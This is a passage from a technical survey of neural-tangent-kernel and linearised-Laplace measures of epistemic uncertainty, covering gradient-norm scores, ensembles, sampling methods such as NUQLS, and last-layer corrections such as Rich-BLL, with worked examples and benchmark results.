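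The posterior variance can be zero even when the prediction error is large. In the straight-line model, two noise-free observations fix w and b, so the variance is zero at every input, including x = 1,000. If the targets came from y = x², the prediction there will be wrong by almost a million. The formula measures uncertainty among the functions that the linearised network can represent, which may not include the true function.

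### Assuming equal covariance in every direction

The gradient-norm score skips the conditioning step. If C equals a constant σ² times the identity matrix, the output variance is

σ² g(x) · g(x) = σ² K(x, x)

Without the constant, which does not affect rankings, this is the squared length of the gradient. That is the first term of the kernel posterior variance, so the gradient-norm score is the prior variance of the linearised network. The training data influence the score because the gradient is computed at the trained parameters, but the score subtracts nothing for inputs that resemble the training examples.

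A two-parameter example shows how much the subtraction can matter. Let the training gradients be (1, 0) and (2, 0), with a unit prior and noise variance 0.1. Then GᵀG has 5 in its first diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere. The data reduce the variance of the first parameter from 1 to 1/(1 + 5/0.1), or 1/51, and leave the variance of the second at 1.

| Test gradient | Gradient-norm score | Kernel posterior variance |
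|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | 4/51, about 0.08 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The two scores rank the inputs in opposite orders. The first test gradient is long but lies in a direction that the training data have already determined, while the second is short and lies entirely in a direction about which the data provide no information.

The two scores disagree only when the noise variance is below 5/3. With noise variance 10, for example, the posterior variance of the first input is 4/1.5, or about 2.7, and both scores rank it higher. As the noise grows, each observation provides less information and the kernel posterior variance approaches the gradient-norm score.

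Grünefeld and colleagues give several reasons for assuming equal covariance in large language models. The original training data are usually unavailable, so any estimate of C must come from substitute text. Such an estimate will understate uncertainty on topics that the substitute text covers and overstate it elsewhere. They also cite findings that the loss of a large network curves sharply in a few parameter directions and hardly at all in most others. Practitioners add a constant, called damping, to the diagonal of the curvature matrix before inverting it. In most directions the damping outweighs the curvature, so the inverse is roughly proportional to the identity. Weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, corresponds to a prior with equal variance in every direction, and the data override this prior only in a small subspace.

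The argument from curvature is based on the number of directions, but an output's variance weights each direction by the gradient's squared component along it. Suppose the data determine only a thousand directions in a network with a billion parameters. If 99% of a test gradient's squared length lies in those thousand, the gradient-norm score can overstate the variance a hundredfold. This is most likely for familiar inputs, because every training gradient lies inside the span of the training gradients. Damping chosen for numerical stability is also weak evidence about the posterior, because it has the same effect as raising the noise variance in the example until the two scores agree.

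### The linearised Laplace approximation

The same variance formula follows from the shape of the loss around a trained network. Minimising a loss with weight decay finds the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, which is the most probable set of parameters under a Gaussian prior. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on that estimate. Its covariance is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Where the loss curves sharply, a small parameter change makes the fit much worse, so the variance is small.

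Each training example contributes two terms to the Hessian. One is the product g gᵀ multiplied by the curvature of the loss with respect to the output. The other is the second derivative of the output itself, multiplied by the residual, which for squared loss is the remaining error. The generalised Gauss–Newton approximation drops the second term. For squared loss with noise variance s², the remaining terms and the prior sum to I + GᵀG/s². Inverting this matrix gives the covariance used to compute the kernel posterior variance.

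Khan, Abedi and colleagues (2019) proved this equivalence for networks of finite width in *Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes*. They showed that the Laplace approximation with Gauss–Newton equals the exact posterior of a linear model whose features are the gradients at the trained parameters. The covariance of the corresponding Gaussian process is therefore the empirical kernel, up to the scale of the prior. *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks* (2020) states the result as an equivalence with Bayesian linear regression, which has an exact solution.

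The equivalence requires the dropped term to be negligible. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, discuss two sufficient conditions. Either every residual is zero, which they consider unrealistic and a sign of overfitting, or the network is linear in its parameters. The one-parameter model u² − 1 with target 1 shows the error when neither holds. If training stops at u² = 1.5, the residual is −0.5, and the squared loss has a true curvature of 5, while Gauss–Newton gives 6. The two agree at an exact fit.

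Immer and colleagues conclude that Gauss–Newton is best understood as replacing the network with its linearisation, and that predictions should therefore use the linearised network too. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network that was 80.9% accurate after ordinary training. They drew parameters from a single Gaussian approximation to the posterior and averaged the resulting predictions, which were 21.7% accurate with the original network and 81.4% accurate with the linearised one. The Gaussian extends to parameter settings that the true posterior rules out, where the original network can behave almost arbitrarily.

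The prior must also have equal variance in every direction. Otherwise, the kernel becomes g(x)ᵀ S g(x′), where S is the prior covariance. The trained parameters must be a MAP estimate, as Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) specify in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, but in practice people often use pretrained weights instead. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) does this and describes the result as a pragmatic, local estimate around one trained solution, because the full posterior may have many separate peaks.

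The linearisation must also be accurate at the test input. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) warns that it can be poor far from the training data, where people most want an uncertainty score to work. The posterior may also not be Gaussian, even with a lot of data. Wilson and colleagues note that the classical theorem behind the Laplace approximation assumes a fixed number of parameters and an ever-growing dataset. Modern networks, however, often have more parameters than training examples.

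### Why training labels do not enter the variance

The kernel posterior variance depends on the training gradients, the test gradient and the noise variance, but not on the targets. Changing the targets while holding the gradients fixed therefore changes the predictions and leaves the variances unchanged.

Suppose a model is trained on the same example 100 times, with gradient (1, 0) and target 1, although the true value is 0. With a unit prior centred on zero and noise variance 0.1, the prediction becomes 1000/1001, or about 0.999. The variance is 1/1001, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the prediction is more than 30 standard deviations from the true value. The variance would be the same if all 100 targets had been correct, or if the targets had conflicted, with half being 1 and half −1.

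A model trained on the same falsehood many times can therefore have almost no epistemic uncertainty about it. This is correct under the model's assumptions, since more data of the same kind would not change the answer. But one of those assumptions, that the targets are the truth plus independent noise, is false in this case.

The variance doesn't depend on the labels, which is useful when labels are reliable but hard to obtain. Ananth and Yue use it to choose which molecular configurations to send for demanding quantum-chemical calculations. After each choice, they reduce the variance of the remaining candidates with the single-observation formula, without waiting for the new label. On held-out configurations from the same simulations, the variance had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the force error, compared with 0.64 for the disagreement among three separately trained networks. The labels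 here come from a physical calculation, so errors arise mostly from gaps in the data rather than from repeated falsehoods.

#### Indirect effects of labels

Labels affect the score through the trained parameters. In the one-parameter model u² − 1, reaching a target of 1 requires u² = 2, where the kernel of the input with itself is 4u² = 8. Reaching a target of 3 requires u² = 4, where the kernel is 16. Changing the target from 1 to 3 therefore doubles the gradient-norm score. But after conditioning on that one training example with noise variance 0.1, the posterior variances are almost equal, at 0.0988 and 0.0994.

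In classification, labels also affect uncertainty through the curvature of the loss. Immer and colleagues show that each training example behaves like an observation whose noise variance is one divided by that curvature. For a two-class model with one logit, the curvature is p(1 − p), so the effective noise variance is 4 for an example the model classifies with probability 0.5 and about 101 for one it classifies with probability 0.99. Examples the model fits confidently therefore reduce the variance of the logit very little. The predicted probability can still be stable, because changing the logit hardly changes a probability near 0 or 1.

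The two main scores converge as a classifier's training probabilities approach 1, provided its gradients stay roughly fixed. The effective noise then grows without bound, and the posterior variance of the logit approaches the squared length of the logit's gradient. However, the gradients may not stay fixed. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez et al., 2026) reports that the kernel of a network trained to separate odd from even handwritten digits diverged when the targets were exactly 0 or 1. A mild penalty for moving away from the starting parameters kept the kernel almost constant.

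Labels can also affect the scores in a third way, through the settings that people tune. Immer and colleagues choose the prior variance by how well the model predicts held-out labels, and Ananth and Yue calibrate their noise term on a validation set. Contradictory labels would raise a fitted noise variance, and this would raise all the posterior variances. A falsehood repeated consistently in the training and validation labels would not have this effect.

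None of these derivations makes the variance depend on whether the training labels are true. If a two-class network has a linear last layer, reversing the sign of that layer's weights and bias reverses every answer, so the new network fits a dataset with every label flipped exactly as well as the old one fitted the original. Some gradient entries change sign, but all the kernel values and every p(1 − p) stay the same. A network trained on labels that are all false can therefore have the same gradient-norm scores and posterior variances as one trained on the true labels.

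### Why an ensemble's variance is not the posterior variance

A common way to measure uncertainty without a formula is to train a deep ensemble, which is several copies of a network with different random starting parameters, and see how much they disagree. An infinite ensemble of infinitely wide networks does not give the kernel posterior variance, even though the fixed-kernel theory describes the training of each member exactly. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) explains why.

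Under squared loss, each ensemble member converges to its own kernel regression solution, and the solutions differ only because the random starting functions differ. The result would be a Bayesian posterior only if the covariance of the starting functions matched the kernel K that governs training. But an untrained network computes a random weighted sum of its final hidden state, and the covariance of such sums equals only the last layer's contribution to the tangent kernel. K also includes the earlier layers' contributions, because training adjusts all the layers.

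Suppose the gradient at a test input is perpendicular to every training gradient and has squared length 4, with 1 coming from the last layer and 3 from the earlier layers. Training leaves the output at that input unchanged. The ensemble's variance there is 1, but the kernel posterior variance is 4.

He and colleagues correct the mismatch by adding to each ensemble member a random function that stays fixed during training. The covariance of this function equals the missing contribution of the earlier layers. If the targets are noisy, each member also needs its own random noise on the targets and a penalty for moving away from its starting point. For example, at a training input whose kernel value with itself is 1, with noise variance 0.1, the posterior variance is 0.091. With the penalty alone, the ensemble's variance is only 0.008, even if its starting functions have the right covariance.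 The noise on the targets adds the other 0.083.

They prove that, in the infinite-width limit, the kernel posterior variance is at least as large as the variance of a standard ensemble, which is at least as large as the variance from training only the last layer. Plenk and colleagues find a similar gap in classification. Even when the starting functions have the right covariance, the Laplace variance is at least as large as their Gaussian approximation to the ensemble's variance.

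A larger variance does not always help, and He et al. say there is no general rule for when it will, because real models are always misspecified to some degree. They trained both kinds of ensemble on the first 700,000 records of a dataset of 2008 flight delays. The modified ensemble predicted slightly worse on the records that came next, but its performance degraded less on records from later in the year.

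### What exact computation costs

The form of the variance that uses training examples requires a Gram matrix with N² entries for N training inputs. Filling it takes on the order of N²P operations for P parameters, and solving the equations takes about N³ more. For 50,000 images and a single output, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries and takes 10 gigabytes at four bytes each, which is feasible on one large processor. For a billion training examples, it would have 10¹⁸ entries, and language models train on far more than a billion predicted tokens.

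The form that uses parameters replaces the N × N matrix with a P × P one, which has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with eight billion parameters. Even a single gradient takes 32 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

The gradient-norm score avoids both matrices. It needs one forward and one backward pass for each scalar output, and no training data, which accounts for much of its appeal for language models. Other approximations keep part of the information in the training gradients. Applied to the example with training gradients (1, 0) and (2, 0), they give different answers:

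| Method | Score for (2, 0) | Score for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior variance | 0.08 | 1 |
| First training example only | 0.36 | 1 |
| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0 |
| Leading direction removed | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient norm | 4 | 1 |

The row for the last layer assumes that the first parameter belongs to the last layer and the second to an earlier one.

### Using fewer examples or fewer parameters

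Using a subset of the training data reduces N. If the gradients and noise are fixed, leaving out observations never lowers the variance, so any error from using a subset overstates the uncertainty. Immer and colleagues found that using as few as 50 training points improved on the ordinary network's predictions, and that adding more always helped. They used 3,200 in their larger image experiments.

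Restricting the calculation to the last layer reduces P instead. The gradient then consists of the final hidden state and a constant entry for the bias. If the gradient has r entries, the method needs an r × r matrix and on the order of r³ + Nr² operations. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), most practical versions of the Laplace approximation work this way.

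The shortcut treats the earlier layers as if their parameters were known exactly, so it understates epistemic uncertainty. It also assigns the same variance to any two inputs that produce the same final hidden state, so an unfamiliar input that the earlier layers map onto a familiar hidden state will get a low variance. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues correct for this by estimating the contribution of the earlier layers from the last-layer features.

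A diagonal approximation keeps all the parameters but ignores the covariances between them. The computation and memory it needs grow only in proportion to P, but it loses information about combinations of parameters. In the straight-line model, one observation at input 1 with noise variance 0.1 constrains the sum of w and b but gives no information about their difference. The exact variance is therefore 0.095 at input 1 and 2 at input −1, whereas the diagonal approximation gives 0.18 at both. Kronecker-factored curvature is an intermediate method that keeps an approximate covariance within each layer and ignores covariances between layers.

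### Low-rank projections and sketches

The training gradients of a network often concentrate in relatively few directions, so another option is to store only the leading k eigenvectors of the Gauss–Newton matrix. Miani and colleagues compute the score as the squared length of the test gradient minus the squared length of its projection onto those eigenvectors. With k = 0, this is the gradient-norm score. If the eigenvectors span every direction that the training data constrain, it is the noise-free posterior variance. For values of k in between, the score treats the leading directions as perfectly known and all the others as completely unknown.

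Memory is the difficulty, because storing k eigenvectors takes kP numbers. The Lanczos algorithm finds them by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix, without forming the matrix. But rounding errors gradually make the vectors it generates less orthogonal, and the standard correction requires storing all of them.

Miani and colleagues compress each vector to a much shorter length s with a random projection, called a sketch, then make the compressed vectors orthogonal again. They prove that this introduces only a small error with high probability if s is large enough. The required s grows with k, but only logarithmically with P. For example, with four million parameters, k = 100 and s = 10,000, storing the full eigenvectors takes 400 million numbers. The sketched version takes about five million, most of them for the projection.

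Using less memory per direction makes room for more directions, but this does not always improve the score. Miani and colleagues gave each method enough memory for three copies of the model's parameters. For a network trained on photographs of clothing, the sketched score detected handwritten digits with an AUROC of 0.94, against 0.80 for the unsketched low-rank score. For a smaller network trained on digits and tested on clothing, the two scores had AUROCs of 0.26 and 0.27, well below chance, while a diagonal approximation reached 0.94. All three scores aim to approximate a variance under the parameters' posterior, and the choice of approximation alone determined whether detection on this second task was better or worse than chance.

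A sketch can also compress the gradients. Ananth and Yue multiply each gradient by a random matrix and compute the posterior variance from the resulting shorter vectors. They prove that the necessary length depends on the effective dimension, which is the sum of λ/(λ + s²) over the eigenvalues λ of the Gram matrix, where s² is again the noise variance. Each eigenvalue adds almost 1 to this sum if it is far above the noise variance and almost 0 if it is far below. In their molecular experiments, lengths from 128 to 2,048 led to similar final errors, with no steady improvement from longer sketches. A full cycle of training, scoring and selection took 2,423 seconds, compared with 6,225 for an ensemble of three networks.

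### Sampling from the posterior

Sampling avoids large matrices altogether. One method starts copies of the linearised network from random perturbations of the trained parameters and trains each copy to fit the data. In the two-parameter example without noise, training returns the first parameter to the same value in every copy and leaves the second at its perturbed value. The copies' predictions agree at the test gradient (2, 0) and have a variance of 1 at (0, 1), which matches the noise-free posterior. Wilson and colleagues base their method on this principle.

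In *Epistemic Uncertainty and Observation Noise with the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Calvo-Ordoñez, Palla and Ciosek (2024) instead train a few additional predictors to estimate the posterior covariance. Their derivation allows for noisy targets, and they tested the method on synthetic regression problems.

Samples also provide whole alternative predictions, which the sketched Lanczos score does not, but variances estimated from them are noisy. The standard error of the estimated variance is about 47% of the true variance with ten independent Gaussian samples, and about 14% with 100.

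## Controlled comparisons with reference measures of uncertainty

A kernel score is meant to approximate how much an output varies across plausible parameter settings. On small enough problems, researchers can compare the score with a more accurate estimate of that variance. They can also build prediction intervals from the score and check how often the intervals contain held-out targets. Researchers have used both tests on the gradient-norm score and on approximations to the kernel posterior variance.

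### Gradient norms against sampled posteriors

Grünefeld and colleagues took their reference values from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which draws many parameter settings from the posterior, using its gradient to move between distant but plausible ones. The variance of a predicted probability across the draws estimates epistemic uncertainty without assuming that the posterior is Gaussian or that the network is linear in its parameters. HMC takes too much computation for large networks, so the test problems were small.

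The binary classification problems had two input coordinates. In one, a straight line separates the classes. In the "XOR" problem, the classes occupy opposite quarters of the plane, and in the third they form concentric rings. The regression problems had one input. The table gives rank correlations with the HMC variance, where 1 means that two measures put the inputs in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated:

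| Problem | Gradient norm | Laplace approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, straight boundary | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Classification, XOR | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Classification, rings | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Regression, linear | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Regression, nonlinear | 0.81 | 0.97 |

On three further problems with more than two classes, the gradient norm had rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.97.

The nonlinear regression problem gives the clearest evidence against assuming equal covariance. The gradient norm and the Laplace approximation both linearise the same 97-parameter network, but only the Laplace approximation uses the curvature of the loss. That curvature was about 15,000 times greater in the steepest direction than in the flattest, so the parameters were far from equally uncertain. In the linear problem, where the gradient norm did almost as well as Laplace, the ratio was 3.2.

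In classification, the curvature made almost no difference, and Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that it is negligible there. The rings problem supports a narrower conclusion, since the two scores ranked its inputs almost identically but neither ranking was close to the HMC one. The remaining error must come from something the scores share, such as the linearisation or the reliance on a single trained solution. The researchers' estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, the average of p(1 − p) over the Laplace posterior, also matched HMC poorly, with a rank correlation of only 0.12 on XOR and 0.11 on rings. They take this as a sign that the Laplace posterior is itself a poor approximation on these problems.

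The scores also agree because both use the gradient of a probability. This gradient contains the factor p(1 − p), so both scores are small wherever the network is confident. The HMC variance tends to be largest near the class boundary. Some of the correlation in classification may therefore reflect the model's confidence rather than the tangent kernel of its logits.

### Whether the approximation improves with size

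The case for using the gradient norm on language models depends on equal covariance becoming a better approximation as networks grow. Grünefeld and colleagues tested this on the rings problem with nine models. The rank correlation was 0.97 for a model with 12 parameters, fell as low as 0.66 at 17,412, and recovered to 0.87 at about a million. The decline was uneven, with correlations of 0.68 at 1,284 parameters and 0.82 at 4,612. They describe the trend as U-shaped, with the recovery starting roughly when the parameters outnumber the training examples.

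HMC becomes impractical beyond about a million parameters, so they repeated the study with mean-field variational inference, which fits an independent Gaussian to each parameter, as the reference. On a problem with 4,000 training examples in four classes, the rank correlation was at least 0.96 for every model, from 132 parameters to 67 million. As the models grew, the Pearson correlation, which also depends on the sizes of the scores, fell from 0.79 to 0.64, recovered to 0.79 at 266,000 parameters, and was 0.70 for the largest model.

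Agreement with this reference is weaker evidence than agreement with HMC. Mean-field inference sets every covariance between parameters to zero, so comparing against it cannot reveal errors that come from ignoring those covariances. The language models the researchers later scored have one to about fourteen billion parameters, at least a thousand times as many as the largest network they compared with HMC. They acknowledge that the trend is not guaranteed to continue at that scale.

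### Covariances estimated from the wrong data

Even if equal covariance is inaccurate, a covariance estimated from substitute text could be worse. Grünefeld and colleagues compare equal covariance with a diagonal estimate made from such text. Both ignore covariances between parameters, so they share that part of the error. The rest of the error is a sum over parameters, where each term is the squared gradient entry times the difference between the true and assumed variance.

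Suppose the real training data have reduced the variance of one parameter to 0.02 and left that of another at 1. The substitute data happen to constrain the other parameter instead:

| Test gradient | True variance | From substitute data | Equal covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |

Equal covariance does not distinguish the two inputs, while the substitute estimate ranks them in the wrong order. In this sense, making no estimate can be better than using a biased one, although equal covariance still overstates the first variance fiftyfold.

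The researchers first tested the argument on the three binary problems, using a network with 1,185 parameters. They split the training data into a top and a bottom half and estimated a covariance from each. Because the problems are symmetric, the ratio of average uncertainty in the top half to that in the bottom half should be about 1. On the rings problem, the ratio was 0.05 with the covariance from the top half, 19.10 with the one from the bottom half, and 1.06 with equal covariance. The contrast was smaller on XOR, where the ratios were 0.62, 4.39 and 1.45, so equal covariance was nearly as lopsided as the covariance from the top half.

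They then fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort posts from 20 internet discussion groups by topic. They estimated covariances for the 15,380 parameters of its final layer from posts about science, computers, recreation, or politics and religion. The reference was an estimate that pooled the samples from all four areas:

| Covariance | Rank correlation with the reference |
|---|---|
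| Representative sample of all four areas | 0.984 |
| Equal covariance | 0.979 |
| Science only | 0.962 |
| Recreation only | 0.946 |
| Computers only | 0.928 |
| Politics and religion only | 0.920 |

Each single-area estimate understated uncertainty most on its own area. For example, the estimate from computer posts gave an average uncertainty relative to the reference of 0.28 on computer posts and 1.88 on politics and religion, after scaling the average ratio to 1. Adding more areas did not reliably help. The variation of these ratios across areas was 0.21 for equal covariance, 0.22 to 0.61 for pairs of areas, and 0.17 to 0.54 for groups of three.

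This experiment measures agreement with a last-layer Laplace estimate, which is another approximation, not a sampled posterior. Its design also favours equal covariance. Each estimate used 200 posts, which can constrain at most 200 of the 15,380 parameter directions, so the rest keep the prior's equal variance. The pooled reference also has equal variance in most directions, which may be why even the worst estimate reached 0.920.

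These results make equal covariance a sensible default when the only substitute data are narrow or of unknown relevance, but they do not show that it resembles the true covariance of a language model. A small representative sample did slightly better than equal covariance. In nonlinear regression, where the researchers had the real training data, using the curvature raised the rank correlation from 0.81 to 0.97. When a model's training data are public, the risk of biased substitutes gives little reason to assume equal covariance.

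### Sampling with linearised networks

When the training data are available, retraining perturbed copies of the linearised network gives samples from the kernel posterior. The version that Wilson and colleagues developed is called NUQLS, short for Neural Uncertainty Quantification by Linearized Sampling. It has four steps:

1. Linearise the trained network around its parameters.
2. Make several copies, usually ten, and add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation γ to every parameter of each copy.
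3. Train each linearised copy on the original data until it fits them again.
4. Use the mean of the copies' outputs as the prediction and their variance as the uncertainty.

The straight-line model shows why the copies' outputs differ where the training data leave them uncertain. Suppose w and b are both 0.5 after training on one example, with input 1 and target 1. Noise moves one copy to w = 0.8 and b = 0.4, so its output at 1 becomes 1.2. Gradient descent can only move the parameters along the training gradient (1, 1), so it lowers both by 0.1, to w = 0.7 and b = 0.3. The output at 1 is correct again, but the output at −1 has changed from 0 to −0.4. Across many copies with γ = 1, the variance is 0 at input 1 and 2 at input −1, which equals the noise-free kernel posterior variance at both inputs.

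Wilson and colleagues prove that this holds in general for squared loss, with the variance multiplied by γ². The proof requires a suitable learning rate and linearly independent training gradients. Linear independence is plausible when parameters far outnumber examples. The theorem covers only the linearised network, so the original network's posterior may have a different variance.

The proof also excludes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. If a linearised network can classify every training example correctly, it can keep lowering this loss by enlarging its logits, so training has no endpoint. In practice the researchers stop after a set number of passes and, as a rule of thumb, choose the largest γ at which the copies still have a lower training loss than the original network. In their tuning experiments, a somewhat higher training loss improved the detection of unfamiliar images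 but seemed to worsen calibration. They suggest that the extra variance comes from directions that the training data do constrain. If so, the setting that best detects unfamiliar images is not the one that best approximates the posterior.

#### Accuracy, calibration and run time

The main competitor was a deep ensemble of ten separately trained networks. Wilson and colleagues compared the methods on nine regression datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of test problems. Calibration error is the gap between how often prediction intervals should contain the target and how often they do. Negative log-likelihood penalises both inaccurate predictions and variances of the wrong size. Lower is better for both:

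| Dataset | Method | Calibration error | Negative log-likelihood | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | NUQLS | 0.002 | −2.40 | 0.15 s |
| | Ensemble | 0.004 | −1.65 | 102 s |
| Concrete | NUQLS | 0.003 | −0.32 | 0.19 s |
| | Ensemble | 0.002 | −0.57 | 29 s |
| Protein | NUQLS | 0.002 | 0.21 | 1.4 s |
| | Ensemble | 0.011 | 0.20 | 1,015 s |
| Song | NUQLS | 0.001 | 0.65 | 92 s |
| | Ensemble | 0.005 | 0.18 | 2,563 s |

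NUQLS had a lower average prediction error than the ensemble on six of the nine datasets and tied with it on two. Its calibration error was lower on seven. The ensemble had the better log-likelihood on six, although some of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The times for NUQLS exclude training the original network. On a dataset of handwritten digits, that training took 257 seconds and NUQLS took another 106, compared with 2,845 seconds for the ensemble, so NUQLS was about eight times faster even with training included. On the same dataset, calibration error was 0.003 for NUQLS, 0.011 for the ensemble and 0.008 for the single network, and accuracy was about 99% for all three.

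The calibration results in regression need some care. Wilson and colleagues rescale all the variances after training, using the scale that minimises calibration error on a validation set. They did not rescale the ensemble's variances. The tuned variance also has to account for everything that makes targets differ from predictions, including random noise, so it no longer measures epistemic uncertainty alone. Good average coverage also does not mean that the variance is larger where the errors are larger, because intervals of one fixed width could achieve the same coverage.

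Two methods can start from the same tangent kernel, make almost equally accurate predictions, and still give variances of very different quality, depending on their settings. The linearised Laplace approximation uses the same gradients as NUQLS, but it assumes noisy targets and requires a prior. On a dataset of power-plant output, its prediction error was 0.243 and that of NUQLS was 0.244, but its calibration error was 0.163, while that of NUQLS rounded to zero. The researchers had also tuned the Laplace noise level and prior on validation data.

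### Adding the earlier layers to a last-layer score

Last-layer methods avoid training extra copies of the network, but they understate uncertainty because they leave out the earlier layers' contribution. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues try to recover that contribution with a method called Rich-BLL (BLL is short for Bayesian last layer).

Let h(x) be the final hidden state plus a constant entry for the bias, and let m(x) be the gradient with respect to all the earlier parameters. Rich-BLL finds the matrix A for which A h(x) best matches m(x) on the training data, in the least-squares sense. It then replaces m(x) with A h(x) everywhere. The variance becomes

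V(x) = h(x)ᵀ [HᵀH/s² + (I + AᵀA)⁻¹]⁻¹ h(x)

where the rows of H are the training inputs' values of h, and s² is the noise variance. The ordinary last-layer formula has the identity matrix I in place of (I + AᵀA)⁻¹. Once A is known, computing the variance costs about as much as it does for the last layer alone, because the matrix to invert is no larger. The method never has to store A itself, which would have a row for every earlier parameter.

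Adding AᵀA can raise the prior variance in a direction but never lower it. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues use this to prove that the Rich-BLL variance is never smaller than the last-layer variance. For example, if the hidden state has one entry and A = 2, the correction raises the variance at h = 1 from 1 to 5 when there is no training data. After one observation there with noise variance 0.1, it raises the variance only from 0.091 to 0.098. The correction therefore matters most in directions where the data provide little information.

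The theorem does not imply that the result is closer to the variance of the full network. In the earlier example, the training gradients are (1, 0) and (2, 0), and only the first parameter belongs to the last layer. The earlier-layer gradient is zero on both training inputs, so A is zero and Rich-BLL reduces to the ordinary last-layer method. It then assigns the test gradient (0, 1) a variance of 0, but the exact value is 1. More generally, two inputs with the same final hidden state still get the same variance. Far from the training data, A h(x) could also be longer than the true gradient, making the variance too large.

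In the experiments, the larger variance usually helped. Rich-BLL had a better negative log-likelihood than the last-layer method on all five UCI regression datasets, with gains from 0.03 on Wine to 0.29 on Concrete. It beat an ensemble on two of them, but a Gaussian process with a standard kernel, unrelated to any neural network, also beat Rich-BLL on two. On CIFAR-10 photographs, a version of Rich-BLL that used a subsample of the training data reduced the calibration error from 0.046 to 0.029. Dropout, which switches off random units and averages the results, reached 0.013.

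The largest gains came in the "wheel bandit", a task that requires exploration. A program repeatedly chooses among actions, and the best action gives a large reward only in a small region of the inputs. A program that underestimates its uncertainty may never try that action there. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues measured regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best action, relative to the regret of choosing at random. In the hardest version, Rich-BLL reduced it from 55.8 to 21.8. A rival method that learns a distribution over the last layer during training scored 24.4, so a program can explore well without accounting for the earlier layers.

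Subsampling had little effect on these results. With 40% of the training data, the regression scores changed by at most 0.03. The researchers also prove that the error from subsampling shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples used, provided the features stay bounded and none is redundant.

### What an ensemble's variance contains

Deep ensembles often serve as the standard for uncertainty estimates, as they did for NUQLS, but their variance has several sources, which Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022) separated in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*. In the infinite-width limit, the members of an ensemble differ only in their random initial functions, but at finite width the random initial weights also give each member a slightly different kernel.

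If each member behaves like its linearisation, its prediction after training is the kernel regression solution

f(x) = f₀(x) + K₀(x, X) K₀⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

Here f₀ is the member's starting function and K₀ is its starting kernel. Giving all members the same average kernel leaves only the variance due to the starting functions, and setting f₀ to zero leaves only the variance due to the kernels. Kobayashi and colleagues also identify a part that requires both sources of randomness, a correlation term, and a small remainder. The parts that involve kernel differences shrink in proportion to one over the width, and the remainder shrinks in proportion to one over the width squared.

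The part of an ensemble's variance due to kernel differences depends on the targets, unlike the kernel posterior variance. With f₀ at zero, each prediction is K₀(x, X)K₀⁻¹y, so doubling the targets doubles every prediction and quadruples the variance. If all members shared one kernel, the targets would move every prediction by the same amount and leave the variance unchanged. Even with different kernels, the variance can't be used to tell true labels from false ones.

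Experiments on subsets of two image collections confirmed the predicted scaling with width. To test whether the effects of each source of randomness persist under ordinary training, the researchers built ensembles that each contained only one source. Subtracting each member's starting function from its trained output removes the randomness due to starting functions. Starting every member from the same weights, then replacing its starting function with that of a different untrained network, removes the kernel differences. For networks trained by ordinary gradient descent on 1,000 images, the modified ensembles behaved much like their linearised counterparts. The theory behind this match assumes that the kernel changes during training by an amount proportional to one over the width. Measurements support that rate, but the proven bound shrinks only as one over the square root of the width.

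Neither source of randomness was consistently better for detection. With linearised networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, the variance due to starting functions detected images of clothing with an AUROC of 0.978, compared with 0.935 for the variance due to kernels and 0.962 for the full ensemble. With networks trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and tested on pictures of house numbers, kernels did better than starting functions, with AUROCs of 0.567 and 0.510. For a larger image classifier trained on all of CIFAR-10, subtracting the starting functions improved detection on most test sets, although Kobayashi and colleagues do not claim that their theory applies there. A kernel score is therefore not shown to be wrong just because it disagrees with a deep ensemble.

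### From a faithful variance to a correct answer

Wilson and colleagues also measured how much the probability of the predicted class varied across the ten copies for each test image. With a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, the median variance was about 0.00000001 for correctly classified images and 0.211 for misclassified ones. For a deep ensemble, the medians were 0.0009 and 0.062.

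The separation is wide, but it does not show how much the tangent kernel adds to the network's own confidence. The factor p(1 − p) makes the variance of a probability tiny for any confident prediction, and confident predictions are usually correct. Medians also do not show how much the two groups overlap. On CIFAR-10, misclassified and unfamiliar images had the same median of 0.178, and the researchers had used the test images as their validation set.

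Comparisons with a sampled posterior cannot establish whether a score finds errors, because the posterior can assign high probability to a mistake that the training labels repeat. Calibration tests compare predictions with outcomes, but the held-out labels usually come from the same source as the training labels and can contain the same mistakes. A score that closely follows the posterior may also be of little use for finding errors. Grünefeld and colleagues found that the gradient norm, which followed the sampled posterior closely on several classification problems, separated language models' wrong answers to trivia questions from right ones little better than chance.

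## Tests on unfamiliar inputs to image classifiers

Sampling a posterior is practical only for small networks. For larger image classifiers, researchers often test instead whether a score separates images like the training data from images of another kind. They train a classifier on part of one collection, such as CIFAR-10, then score the held-out images along with images from another collection, such as photographs of house numbers. The test works for a network of any size and needs no labels for the unfamiliar images, since their source is known.

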